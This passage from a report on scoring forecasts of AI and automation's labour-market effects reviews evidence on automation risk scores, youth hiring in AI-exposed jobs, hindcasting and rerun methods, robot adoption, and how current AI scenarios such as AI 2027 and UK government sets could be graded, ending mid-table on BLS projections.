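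These false credits are probably common, because work that is easy to automate is often easy to move abroad as well. Both automation and offshoring require instructions that can be written down and results that can be sent over a network. Similarly, according to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), an article on French data, the more of a job people can do from home, the easier it is to automate. A score that ranks such jobs as risky will look accurate after a decade of offshoring even if nobody automates them.

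### Do the scores predict unemployment?

Employment counts also miss people who lose their jobs while an occupation grows. Frank, Ahn and Moro (2025), in *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk*, a study in the journal PNAS Nexus, looked for them in the records of state unemployment insurance offices. The offices report every month how many people receive benefits and what their last occupation was. For each occupational group, state and month from 2010 to 2020, the researchers calculated:

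Unemployment risk = benefit recipients / (benefit recipients + people employed)

If 3,000 former office workers in a state receive unemployment benefits and 97,000 people work in offices there, the unemployment risk for office workers is 3%. Across all occupational groups and states, the correlation between this risk and a group's share of employment was only −0.13. In Nebraska, the unemployment risk of computing and mathematical occupations rose along with their share of employment, with a correlation of 0.86.

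They then tested how much of the variation in unemployment risk the published scores could explain.

| Included in the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne's probabilities | 0.1% |
| Arntz and colleagues' probabilities | 10.7% |
| All the scores together | 29.8% |
| Skills, education, state, year and month | 57.4% |
| Skills, education, state, year, month and all the scores | 75.5% |

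Frey and Osborne's probabilities were useless for this purpose, and the best single score was weak. Frank and colleagues interpret the last two rows more favorably. They argue that each score captures a different side of automation, and that the extra 18 points are evidence that technology contributes to unemployment, though they acknowledge that they have not shown causation.

There is more reason to doubt the 18 points, because the data cover only about 22 broad occupational groups and each group's scores stay the same from month to month. A dozen fixed scores can nearly identify each group, so the model may simply have learned that some kinds of worker, such as builders, claim benefits more often than others. Testing the model on held-back data doesn't solve this if the same groups appear in both the training and test data. One of the scores also dates from 2024, so the exercise explains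 the 2010s in hindsight rather than forecasting them.

The combined model does not support Frey and Osborne's ranking either. In its fullest version, their probabilities have a negative coefficient, meaning that a higher probability of automation goes with a lower unemployment risk once the model includes the other variables. Because the scores overlap, single coefficients are hard to interpret.

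### Young people who never get the job

Unemployment records sort people by their last job, so a graduate who has never found work as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. Employment counts do fall when employers hire fewer people, but slowly. If 100 of an occupation's 1,000 workers leave each year and employers normally replace them all, hiring only 80 people reduces hiring by 20% but employment by only 2% in the first year.

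*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to separate workers by age. The August 2026 version follows 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to large language models, and compares employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with employment in June 2026.

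Total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and in the most exposed fifth by 4%. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed fifths was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other three (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older age groups had no comparable gap. The decline barely shows in the totals because people aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the sample.

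Reduced hiring explains the gap. The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as the rate for other young workers. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found flat or rising employment in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

They do not claim that AI caused all of this, and their own checks give good reasons for caution:

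- Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9. Education may be a rival explanation, since the pandemic disrupted schooling. It may also be how AI has its effect, if AI is best at what people learn from textbooks.
- The exposed occupations had boomed among young workers during the pandemic. About 13 of the 30 points they have lost since mid-2020, relative to the least exposed, only undid that boom.
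- Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13% in the ADP sample but 2% in the American Community Survey, a national household survey, where it was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Iscenko and Millet (2026) think the whole diagnosis is flawed. A rival explanation is interest rates, which began rising in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that controlling for an occupation's sensitivity to interest rates barely changed the gap. But they measured that sensitivity mostly with pre-2020 data from goods industries, so the measure may not suit office work. They argue more convincingly that the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall.

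Government records are consistent with the payroll data. *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that hiring of people aged 22 to 24 in the most exposed combinations of industry and state fell immediately after ChatGPT's release. After ten quarters, their employment there was down 12%, mainly because fewer of them were hired.

*Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. But terminations also fell, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that use AI intensively and other firms. A check based on total employment at those firms would therefore have missed the fall in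 young people's hiring.

The evidence from Canada is weaker. The Bank of Canada's *Les premiers signes d'un ajustement du marché du travail canadien à l'IA* reports little sign that AI is having a large effect on the labour market, but some hints that certain people find it harder to get work in the occupations most exposed to AI.

In the ADP sample, hiring has slowed since 2022 at every level of exposure to AI, so only the difference between exposed jobs and the rest can count as evidence about AI's effect. If hiring fell by 20% in exposed jobs and 18% in the rest, for example, AI could explain two percentage points of the fall in exposed jobs.

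Together, the American and French studies make it likely that hiring of young people has weakened more in occupations exposed to AI than in others, but it is unsettled how much of this is due to AI.

### Why wages can mislead

Having fewer junior workers also distorts average wages. A team with four juniors on $50,000 and six seniors on $100,000 has an average salary of $80,000. If three juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, the average rises 16%, to about $93,000, even though nobody has had a raise.

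Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at pay separately for people who stayed with the same employer and for new recruits. Among those who stayed, pay after inflation grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly related to exposure. Both differences were small next to the gap in employment, but the records cover only base pay, leaving out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the well-paid exposed occupations.

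Even with clean wage data, scenarios would be hard to score. Autor and Thompson argue that automation's effect on wages depends on which tasks it takes over. If it takes the easy ones, the remaining job needs more expertise, so fewer people may do it for higher pay. If it takes the expert ones, more people can do the job and pay may fall. Satellite navigation did something like this to taxi driving when it replaced drivers' knowledge of the streets. Wages can therefore rise under heavy automation, so the faster wage growth that Broady and colleagues found in the high-risk group doesn't show how much those jobs were automated.

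### Is employment a fair test?

Frey and Osborne can answer any employment test by repeating that they did not try to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Coelli and Borland accept this and read the study as a forecast of the jobs that would be lost if new technology were the only influence on employment, so they did not ask whether the predicted losses had occurred. In 2026, Broady and colleagues made a version of the same defence, arguing that automation scores are better understood as signs that an occupation will be restructured than as forecasts of decline.

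Rising demand can explain why a single occupation with a high risk score, such as personal care aides, still grew. It explains results across 700 occupations less well. Demand raises employment in some occupations and lowers it in others, so unless it happens to favour the risky ones, a good risk score should still have some relationship with employment growth. Coelli and Borland looked only for such a relationship and could not find one after accounting for routine work.

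The defence also makes the score impossible to disprove if growth in an occupation means that demand made up for automation, decline means that automation arrived, and no change means that the work is being restructured. Such a score gives a ministry little help in deciding what support to offer. Workers who are about to lose their jobs need help to change occupation, those whose tasks will change need training at work, and the rest need neither. Frank and colleagues point out that almost all the exposure studies describe the link between their scores and job loss as uncertain, yet almost all use job loss to explain why the scores matter.

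Frey and Osborne didn't have to make a claim about employment, but they should have said what else people could observe if they were right. Restructuring, at least, can be tested. Frank and colleagues used successive editions of O*NET to track the skills that about 700 occupations require, and found that skills changed more in occupations with higher Frey and Osborne probabilities. This is modest support, because the probabilities explained only a small part of the change and O*NET updates each occupation only about once every five years.

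### One score, several verdicts

Frey and Osborne's probabilities now have a record on four outcomes, each without allowing for routine work:

| Outcome | Result | Verdict if risk means harm or disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Employment growth, 2013–18 (Coelli and Borland) | Slower where risk was higher | Pass |
| Unemployment risk, 2010–20 (Frank and colleagues) | 0.1% of variation explained | Fail |
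| Wage growth, 2019–24 (Broady and colleagues) | Fastest in the high-risk group | Fail |
| Change in required skills (Frank and colleagues) | More where risk was higher | Pass |

A supporter could publish only the first and last rows, and a critic only the middle two, without either misreporting anything. Testing more outcomes also makes it more likely that a score will pass by chance. A score with no predictive value has a 5% chance of passing a single test at the usual threshold, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten independent tests (1 − 0.95^10).

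The evidence on AI exposure scores has changed as newer data became available. American studies up to 2019 found no link between employment and either the 2018 score for suitability for machine learning or Felten, Raj and Seamans's measure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues reran their analysis with the 2018 score and later versions of the Felten measure, they found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 10 to 13% since November 2022 in the most exposed fifth of occupations. The scores may have been right before the effects appeared, but they came with no prediction that those effects would appear among people in their early twenties, so the researchers who identified that group deserve part of the credit.

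Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) measures exposure to AI by combining what language models could do with how people actually use them. It found no systematic link between exposure and higher unemployment since late 2022, but found signs of slower hiring of younger workers.

The choice of calculation also affects the result. Earlier versions of the ADP study led with an estimate that adjusted for shocks to individual firms, which showed a 13% decline on data to July 2025. The August 2026 version leads with a simpler comparison, which gives 15% on data to the same month. The paper discloses the switch and gives the sensible reason that the simpler figure needs no modelling choices. Without that disclosure, a reader comparing the old 13% with the new 19% would have thought the gap had grown by six points, when it grew by four on a constant measure.

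Fixing the outcome in advance prevents people from later picking whichever measure supports their claim. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now publish their indicators regularly, so anyone who believes that AI is closing off entry-level work can commit today to a test using the ADP data for June 2028. The test would measure employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the other three fifths. If the shortfall is well below 19%, the claim has failed, even if wages or job advertisements in those occupations look bad that year.

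## Hindcasting: separating wrong assumptions from wrong models

When predicted job losses don't appear, the easiest way to defend the forecast is to say that employers were slow to buy the machines. An evaluator can test that explanation by applying the model to the past period, either as a hindcast or as a rerun.

A hindcast applies a method to an earlier period using only what people knew when the period began. Bishop and Carter's trend forecast for 1989, which used no data from after 1980, is an example. A hindcast shows how well someone using the method at the time would have done, including any errors caused by wrong assumptions about the economy.

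A rerun keeps the old model but replaces its assumptions with what actually happened. For example, a rerun of the BLS projections for 2014–24 would put the economy's actual growth into the same model to test whether the projections for individual occupations are now accurate. The rerun deliberately uses later knowledge, but only for the inputs.

### Two errors in one gap

The two errors that Howerton and Lessler distinguish add up to the difference between a projection and the outcome:

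Observed gap = model error + scenario deviation

The gap between a projection and the actual outcome is the sum of model error and scenario deviation. Model error is the projection minus what would have happened if its assumptions had come true. Scenario deviation is what would have happened under those assumptions minus what did happen. The gap is easy to measure, but its two parts are hard to measure because both depend on an outcome that never occurred.

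Take an invented occupation with 100,000 workers. A scenario assumes that 40% of employers will adopt a new technology within ten years, but only 10% do. Suppose that every 10 points of adoption really removes 5,000 jobs. The occupation then ends the decade with 95,000 workers, and would have ended it with 80,000 if adoption had reached 40%. The scenario deviation is 80,000 − 95,000, or −15,000, for anyone who assumed 40%. Three models that share the assumption can still fare very differently:

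| Model | Jobs forecast at 40% adoption | Observed gap | Model error | Scenario deviation | Sum of both errors, ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 80,000 | −15,000 | 0 | −15,000 | 15,000 |
| Timid | 95,000 | 0 | +15,000 | −15,000 | 30,000 |
| Alarmist | 60,000 | −35,000 | −20,000 | −15,000 | 35,000 |

The accurate model looks wrong only because its adoption figure was wrong. The timid model looks perfect because its adoption figure was four times too high and its effect per adopter four times too low, so the two errors cancelled. A ministry that relied on the timid model would expect 5,000 lost jobs when adoption reached 40%, but the actual loss would be 20,000. Howerton and Lessler suggest adding the absolute values of the two errors, as in the last column, to expose such cases.

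Rerunning the models at 10% adoption gives 95,000 jobs for the accurate model, 98,750 for the timid one and 90,000 for the alarmist one. The rerun shows that the timid and alarmist models are wrong, but their errors are only a quarter of what they were at 40%. A small error under the conditions that occurred therefore doesn't guarantee a small error under the conditions a scenario describes.

### Three ways to estimate model error

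Nobody can observe the world with 40% adoption, so a checker has to estimate the model error there. Howerton and Lessler compare three methods, using vaccination in their examples. Applied to automation, they would work like this:

| Method | What the checker does | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Closest scenario | Scores only the projections whose assumptions nearly came true | A scenario close to reality, and a rule for what counts as close |
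| Rerun and extrapolate | Reruns the model at each region's actual adoption, then fits a curve showing how its error changes with adoption | Many regions with different adoption, and honest reruns |
| Estimate the missing outcome | Fits a curve to actual jobs and adoption across regions, reads off the jobs expected at 40%, and compares the forecast with that | Many regions with different adoption, and data on whatever else affects jobs there |

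Howerton and Lessler tested the methods on simulated epidemics in 50 places. Each model projected how many people would catch the disease at 30% and at 50% vaccination, and actual vaccination in each place fell between the two. Because the researchers had written the "true" epidemic, they could calculate what would have happened at 30% and 50% and check each method's answer against the result.

The closest-scenario method gave biased answers for both scenarios, even though every place was within 10 points of one of them. In some places the errors in the assumption and the model cancelled, and in others a nearly perfect projection looked bad because vaccination had differed from the assumption. The COVID-19 hub had to rely on this method, which Howerton and Lessler now recommend only when the others are impossible.

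The other two methods estimated the average error about equally well. Rerunning and extrapolating reproduced the full spread of errors in 14 of 20 comparisons, and estimating the missing outcome did so in 10. Estimating the missing outcome also failed badly without data on how fast the disease spread in each place.

Howerton and Lessler nevertheless prefer estimating the missing outcome in most cases, and advise using both methods where possible. Their main reason is that a rerun depends on the modellers' honesty, which the simulation assumed. That seems right, particularly when forecasters have a reputation at stake.

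The simulation was an easy test for all three methods because the models had nearly the right structure, the data contained no measurement errors, and actual vaccination lay between the two scenarios. The methods are harder to apply to automation. If a scenario assumes 40% adoption and no region has exceeded 15%, any fitted curve has to extend far beyond the data.

### How much adoption there was

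The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the robot industry's trade body, estimates how many industrial robots each country has. It counts machines, such as welding arms, that are automatically controlled, reprogrammable and able to do several jobs, but not looms or software. The IFR's *China overtakes USA in robot density* (2022) gives a world average of 69 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in 2015 and 141 in 2021.

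Robot use doubled in six years, but the United States contributed little to the increase. Factories installed 517,385 robots worldwide in 2021, more than half of them in China (IFR, 2022). American factories installed 34,987, down from 40,373 in 2018. American carmakers, the biggest buyers, had been cutting back on robot purchases for five years.

The US Census Bureau has asked firms about AI as well as robots. In *Advanced Technologies Adoption and Use by U.S. Firms*, Zolas, Kroff and colleagues (2020) surveyed data from about 850,000 firms and found that advanced technologies were rare in 2017 and concentrated in larger, older firms. In *Automation and the Workforce*, Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analysed the next round, which went to more than 300,000 firms and covered 2016 to 2018.

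| Technology | Firms using it | Workers employed at those firms |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 2.0% | 15.7% |
| AI | 3.2% | 12.6% |
| Dedicated equipment | 19.6% | 36.4% |
| Specialised software | 40.2% | 64.4% |

A scenario that assumed 40% adoption of specialised software would have been exactly right if it meant 40% of firms, and far too low if it meant 40% of workers. Neither column measures how much of the work the technology did. If a bank with 50,000 staff used one chatbot, all 50,000 would count in the right-hand column. Only 15–18% of the firms using AI or robots described their use as high.

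The adoption figures are also uncertain. The earlier survey put AI use at 5.8% of firms, nearly twice the later figure, although the later survey covered three years instead of one. Acemoglu and colleagues call the two rounds close and point out that they defined the technologies differently. "Close" is fair for robots, which went from 1.4% to 2.0%, but anyone who needs an AI adoption figure for a rerun has to choose between two very different official numbers.

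### What robots did to employment

Georgieff and Milanez found that countries adding more robots did not have slower job growth, but they acknowledge that this finding is only suggestive. They measured the percentage growth in robots, so a country that went from 1,000 to 3,000 would rank far above one that went from 200,000 to 250,000. Booming factories also tend to buy robots and hire people at the same time, which can hide any jobs that the robots replaced.

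Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, dealt with that problem by comparing 722 American commuting zones, areas within which most people live and work. They calculated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries before robots became common and the later spread of robots in each industry. A zone full of car plants therefore has higher exposure than one full of hospitals. American industries might have bought robots because they were struggling, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the spread of robots in the same industries in Europe, where adoption was ahead.

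From 1990 to 2007, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of a zone's population in work by 0.39 percentage points, or about six workers per robot. The more exposed zones had followed a similar path to the others between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already declining for other reasons. The losses were heaviest among assemblers, machinists, welders and similar workers.

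The national effect is smaller, because robots in one zone make goods cheaper for everyone else. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate it at 0.2 points, or about 400,000 jobs and 3.3 workers per robot. They advise more caution with this figure because it depends on assumptions about trade between zones. Extending the data to 2014 lowers the estimate to 0.15 points.

Researchers have not found the same loss in Europe. *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), which summarises this literature, reports that robots destroyed factory jobs in Germany but business services gained enough jobs to leave no net loss locally. *Does robotization affect job quality?* (2022) also reports that European studies do not find the negative effect seen in the United States.

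Studies of individual firms can give an even more favorable picture. French and Spanish firms that bought robots expanded, but they took business from competitors. In the Census survey, most adopters said the technology had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were split between increases and decreases. Acemoglu and colleagues warn that such answers are compatible with job losses across an industry, because the answers don't cover firms that lost customers to adopters.

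The American result is the strongest evidence of job losses, and it is compatible with the OECD finding. Average employment growth in the 21 countries ranged from −2% in Finland to 29% in Ireland, so an effect of a fraction of a percentage point would not show up in such a coarse comparison.

### Rerunning a robot scenario from 2015

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) published two robot scenarios in 2015 that now allow a rough rerun. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2017) wrote in *Robots and jobs* that the world had 1.5 to 1.75 million industrial robots at the time and that BCG expected 4 to 6 million by 2025. The actual number was 5 million, according to the IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which is in the middle of BCG's range.

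Acemoglu and Restrepo turned these scenarios into forecasts for American jobs. They calculated that if the world's stock of robots quadrupled, the United States would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers by 2025 and the share of the population in work would be 1 percentage point lower. Under BCG's cautious scenario, that share would be 0.6 points lower.

The rerun needs the number of robots that American factories actually added. IFR figures give or imply installations for six of the years since 2015, including a preliminary 38,000 for 2025 in the IFR's *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026), and these average about 35,000 a year. The IFR assumes that a robot lasts 12 years, so the 2025 stock would be about 12 × 35,000, or 420,000. The country had added 180,000 robots between 1993 and 2014, so the 2014 stock was at least that large. The stock therefore grew by no more than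 about 240,000 robots, or two per thousand workers by Acemoglu and Restrepo's conversion, in which 120,000 robots equal one per thousand.

| | Robots added per thousand US workers | Effect on the share of people in work |
|---|---|---|
| BCG's aggressive scenario | 5.25 | −1.0 points |
| BCG's cautious scenario | About 3 | −0.6 points |
| Rerun with actual robots | About 2 at most | −0.4 points at most |

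Even if the estimated effect of each robot is exactly right, the aggressive forecast was at least 0.6 points too pessimistic because of its robot numbers alone. The error doesn't show in the world total because the forecast apparently assumed that American robots would multiply as fast as the world's, but most of the growth was in China, which installed 59% of new robots in 2025 (Popa, 2026, *Europe is moving ahead more slowly*).

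The rerun corrects the input but can't show whether the model was right, because an effect of 0.4 points over ten years is too small to find in national employment, which a pandemic and an ageing population also affected. Comparing zones that have many robots with zones that have few, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did for the earlier period, would be a much better test. It is also close to Howerton and Lessler's method of estimating the missing outcome.

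### Does slow adoption explain the missing losses?

There are far too few robots to cause mass job losses. If the 47% in Frey and Osborne's study had meant lost jobs, about 65 million jobs would have disappeared. At 3.3 jobs lost per robot, that would take about 20 million robots, four times as many as the world had in 2025. This estimate is crude because Frey and Osborne expected software to do much of the work and the effect per robot could change as robots spread, but refining it would not close so wide a gap.

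On the available data, slow adoption is a good explanation for AI, since only 3% to 6% of firms used it in the late 2010s.

Slow adoption doesn't explain everything. Nearly two thirds of American workers already worked at firms with specialised software, and about a third of those firms, weighted by employment, said they used it to automate tasks. Yet most adopters reported no change in the size of their workforce. Part of the explanation must be what happens after adoption, such as the extra demand that cheaper output can bring.

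Slow adoption should be classified by whether the author assumed adoption or predicted it. If a scenario says "suppose that 40% of firms adopt" and only 10% do, the gap is scenario deviation, because the author never claimed that 40% would. If the author predicted 40% adoption, the same gap is a failed forecast. Frey and Osborne wrote that truck driving would "soon be automated", so a shortage of automated trucks counts as a failed forecast.

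The firms' own reasons further weaken the excuse. When asked what had held them back, they most often said that the technology did not apply to their business or cost too much to deploy and integrate. High cost fits the view that machines could do the work and that firms would eventually adopt them. But "not applicable" may mean that the machines couldn't do the work, which would count against the technical judgment.

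### Why Frey and Osborne's method cannot be rerun

Frey and Osborne's classifier can't be rerun with observed adoption rates, such as the 3.2% of firms that used AI, because adoption isn't one of its inputs. It would give cashiers the same probability of automation whether every shop had installed self-checkouts or none had.

Frey and Osborne's production function includes computer capital, but they did not use the function to calculate the 47%, so changing the amount of capital would not change that result.

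The 70 labels are a different obstacle to a hindcast. Testing the method on 1999 to 2018, for example, would require job descriptions from 1999 and a panel of experts with the opinions of 1999. Those opinions might have differed a good deal from the ones behind the 2013 labels. In 2003, Autor, Levy and Murnane still put truck driving among the jobs that computers had little prospect of taking over. Ten years later, after driverless cars had begun to work, Frey and Osborne expected the opposite. Using the 2013 labels for 1999 would credit the method with foresight that nobody had in 1999.

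McKinsey's 2017 work is better suited to a rerun because adoption is one of its inputs. A checker who had the model could replace the slow, medium and fast adoption paths with the actual one and recalculate the number of displaced jobs. But McKinsey published its results, not a model that outsiders can run. The checker would also need adoption measured in hours of work, while the Census Bureau counts the firms that have adopted the technology.

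### How later knowledge leaks in

A hindcast is useful only if it contains no information from after its starting date. Such information gets in more easily than people expect and nearly always makes the method look better.

Atalay tests Frey and Osborne's probabilities against employment growth from 2010 to 2019, on the grounds that they made their projections at the start of the decade. But the Oxford workshop behind those probabilities met in early 2013, three years into the test period, so hindsight could have influenced the experts' judgments. The effect is probably slight because they were judging technology, not employment, but strictly speaking the test should begin in 2013.

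Hindsight can also affect a hindcast through the choice of which forecast to report. Someone who tests ten versions of a trend forecast and reports the most accurate one has used the outcome to choose, even if each version used only old data. Bishop and Carter avoided this by publishing both the raw trend and their business-cycle correction, even though the correction made the forecast worse.

Reruns have the same weakness. Howerton and Lessler point out that modellers who rerun their own work know how things turned out and may have reasons to make their model look good. A modeller might fix a "bug" that happens to bring the result closer to the truth. They suggest that modellers write down beforehand a simple stand-in that gives the model's projection at any value of the input. In the invented occupation, the alarmist model's stand-in would be "1,000 jobs lost per point of adoption", and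 anyone could rerun it without asking the modeller.

Language models make leakage much worse. Suppose a checker asks a model trained in 2026 to pretend it is 2013 and forecast American occupations to 2023. Its training text includes a decade of articles about the boom in home care, the collapse of telemarketing and the pandemic, and telling the model to ignore everything after 2013 does not remove what it learned from them.

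If a forecast repeats an actual outcome, a careful reader might spot the leak. A leak is harder to catch when the model gives sensible reasons that were all available in 2013, such as an ageing population, but gives them the right weight only because later texts did. Letting the model search the web can also leak later information, since publishers revise old pages without changing their dates.

Checkers can look for leakage by removing the occupation's name and describing the work in general terms, though a model can often guess the occupation from the description. They can also use a model trained only on text from before 2013, but it would have far less text to learn from and would probably be much weaker.

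The most informative check is to compare the model's results before and after its training data end. Suppose it predicts the direction of change correctly for 85% of occupations in the earlier period and 62% in the later one, while a forecast that every occupation grows is right for 60% in both. The model's lead has fallen from 25 points to 2, and most of the earlier lead probably came from memorized outcomes. A high score from the earlier period alone is almost no evidence of forecasting skill, though the later period may be short and the comparison needs many occupations to be reliable.

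The only way to be sure a forecast wasn't fitted to the outcome is to make it before the outcome exists. Atalay has done this with Frey and Osborne's probabilities. In 2020 he took the weights that had best combined them with the BLS projections for the 2010s and used the same weights to project each occupation's share of employment from 2019 to 2029. He could not have fitted those weights to the 2020s, so comparing his projections with the 2029 employment data will be a fairer test of the probabilities than any hindcast.

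## How to write AI scenarios that can be scored

The 2013–2021 estimates are hard to check mainly because they don't specify what would count as automation, by what date it would happen, or which data would measure it. Anyone writing about AI and jobs today can specify all three before publishing. Some of the best-known current work specifies much of this, and some specifies almost none.

### Two sets of scenarios for 2030

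Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four ways AI could develop, from a stall to an acceleration. They wrote the paper for the OECD as a "baseline for analysing future developments", meaning a common starting point for discussion, not a simple forecast for others to beat. The scenarios are about AI's future capabilities, so they contain no scorable claims about jobs.

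The OECD's AI scenarios for 2030 may be easy to score on AI ability because they are based on its AI Capability Indicators, a scale for rating what AI systems can do. In 2030, a checker could rate AI on the same scale and see which scenario came closest. But the OECD still labels the indicators a beta version. If it changes the scale before 2030, the ratings will be hard to compare, as employment data are when occupational codes change, unless the OECD also rates the 2030 systems on the old scale.

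The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) was written for British policymakers and has much more on jobs. Its five scenarios run from "Slow Burn", where AI displaces workers only in certain roles and sectors, to "Take-Off", where AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and unemployment rises above recession levels. The office rated each scenario from 1 to 5 on six scales, including capability, adoption and labour displacement, but gave no likelihoods.

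The UK government's previous set, the *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, treated displacement as part of adoption. After comments from peer reviewers, the government improved on this by scoring the two separately in the new set. In "Augmented Growth", adoption scores 4 and displacement 2, because firms use AI to produce more and keep people involved in most tasks. In "Open Frontier", both score 3. In 2030, someone could therefore find that the government was right about adoption but wrong about jobs, which nobody can do with Frey and Osborne's work.

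Few of the statements are precise enough for such a verdict, however. In "Transformation Economy", the fourth story, unemployment is at "recession-era levels". British unemployment peaked at about 8.5% after the 2008 financial crisis and at nearly 12% in the 1980s, so a rate of 9% could count as a hit or a miss. The story's one clear number is that only half of the workers AI replaces find new jobs, but checking it would require deciding which workers AI had replaced.

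The office also writes that the real future will include elements of each scenario and could move from one to another, which no future could contradict. Because the scenarios leave out any action by the UK government, a miss could be blamed on a single new law or retraining programme. Both choices make sense in a tool for testing policies, but together they make it impossible to grade the set as a whole. None of the claims about jobs can be scored before 2030, although two scenarios include a market correction in 2028.

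### A scenario that its authors graded

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) makes far riskier predictions. Published in April 2025, it follows an invented company called OpenBrain almost month by month until its systems surpass humans at every task in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues call it their best guess, which makes it closer to a forecast than a scenario, though they think the 2027 part could plausibly happen about five times faster or slower.

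Much of the late 2026 chapter, "AI Takes Some Jobs", can be checked now. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that the stock market would rise 30% in 2026. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had gained nearly 9% over the 52 weeks to 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *S&P 500 Gains Nearly 9% Over 52 Weeks* (2026). To reach 30%, it would need to gain about another fifth in December, so on this index the forecast will almost certainly be right about direction and wrong about size. But Kokotajlo and colleagues did not name an index, so a defender could look for one that did better.

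The sentences about jobs are weaker. One says that AI has started to take jobs and has also created new ones, which was probably already true when the story came out. Another says that the job market for junior software engineers is "in turmoil". A defender could cite the 20% fall in employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 that Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) report in *Employment Effects of Artificial Intelligence*. But they measure that fall from late 2022, more than two years before the story appeared, so part of it had already happened by then.

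The AI Futures Project has graded its scenario *AI 2027* twice. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) converts each measurable prediction into a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The scenario had the leading AI company worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI took about six months to reach that value, a pace of roughly a third. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems fix real software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. Revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

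Their overall result, a pace of about 65%, is an average across categories of prediction. The 15 individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The researchers averaged by category so that computing power, the subject of seven predictions, would not dominate. That is a good reason, but they gave it after seeing the results. The pace also depended on the reference point. For the length of coding task that AI can complete, it was 104% compared with the central run of their forecasting model and 66% compared with the graph they had published, which contained an error. The published graph is the fairer standard because it is what readers saw.

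In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and put the pace at 70–90%. Some of the rise may come from changes in method, since the researchers had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, on which the story had done badly. They also wondered whether they should have chosen a different measure of public attention to AI, their biggest miss. The survey they used may be a poor measure, but forecasters can nearly always find a reason to dislike a measure on which their prediction failed.

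Even so, hardly any other scenario writers have made their work this easy to check. The researchers publish a spreadsheet of their grades, report misses alongside hits, and run a forecasting model on a public website where anyone can change the inputs. They also publish their revisions. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's human software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028. A checker should score every dated version, because the latest one always benefits from the most hindsight.

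Since August, their forecasts have also been conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, which they say they had not made clear before. If governments slow AI down, the forecasts will no longer apply, but that won't make them wrong. To score them, someone will have to judge whether a given delay was technical or political.

### Economic forecasts under stated rates of AI progress

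Forecasters can also give numbers for several possible futures. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked people what would happen to the American economy overall, and then what would happen if AI progressed at a particular rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the work, which has the same title, lists 401 people from the general public, 69 economists, 52 specialists in the AI industry or AI policy, and 38 forecasters with very accurate records. They answered between October 2025 and February 2026. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2026), a technology blogger, the questions covered the next five and 25 years, and respondents chose among three descriptions of AI in 2030.

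Government agencies and private forecasters typically expect annual economic growth of 2.0% over the medium run, which provides a baseline for scoring the overall forecasts. The median respondent in each group expected 2.5%, so the respondents' forecast will be more accurate than the baseline if growth is above 2.25% and less accurate if it is lower. The respondents also expected labour force participation, the share of people who have a job or are looking for one, to fall slightly, about as much as an ageing population would explain. Participation is a poor measure of displacement, though, because someone who loses a job to AI and looks for another still counts as participating.

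The conditional forecasts separate errors about technology from errors about economics in advance, while a rerun tries to do this afterwards. If AI progress turns out to be slow, the respondents' answers for the slow case can be scored directly. However, at most one set of conditional answers can be scored, and someone first has to decide which case occurred. The "rapid" case has AI surpassing human performance on "many cognitive and physical tasks". Two reasonable judges could disagree in 2030 about what counts as "many", so it would help if the researchers named the judges or the tests now.

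### How the BLS adds AI to its projections

The BLS publishes the occupational forecasts that are easiest to score, though it is reluctant to call them forecasts. Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025) explain in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* how the agency, in its 2023–33 projections, treated occupations that AI might affect.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Main reason given |
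|---|---|---|
| Software developers | +17.9% | Demand for software outweighs higher productivity |
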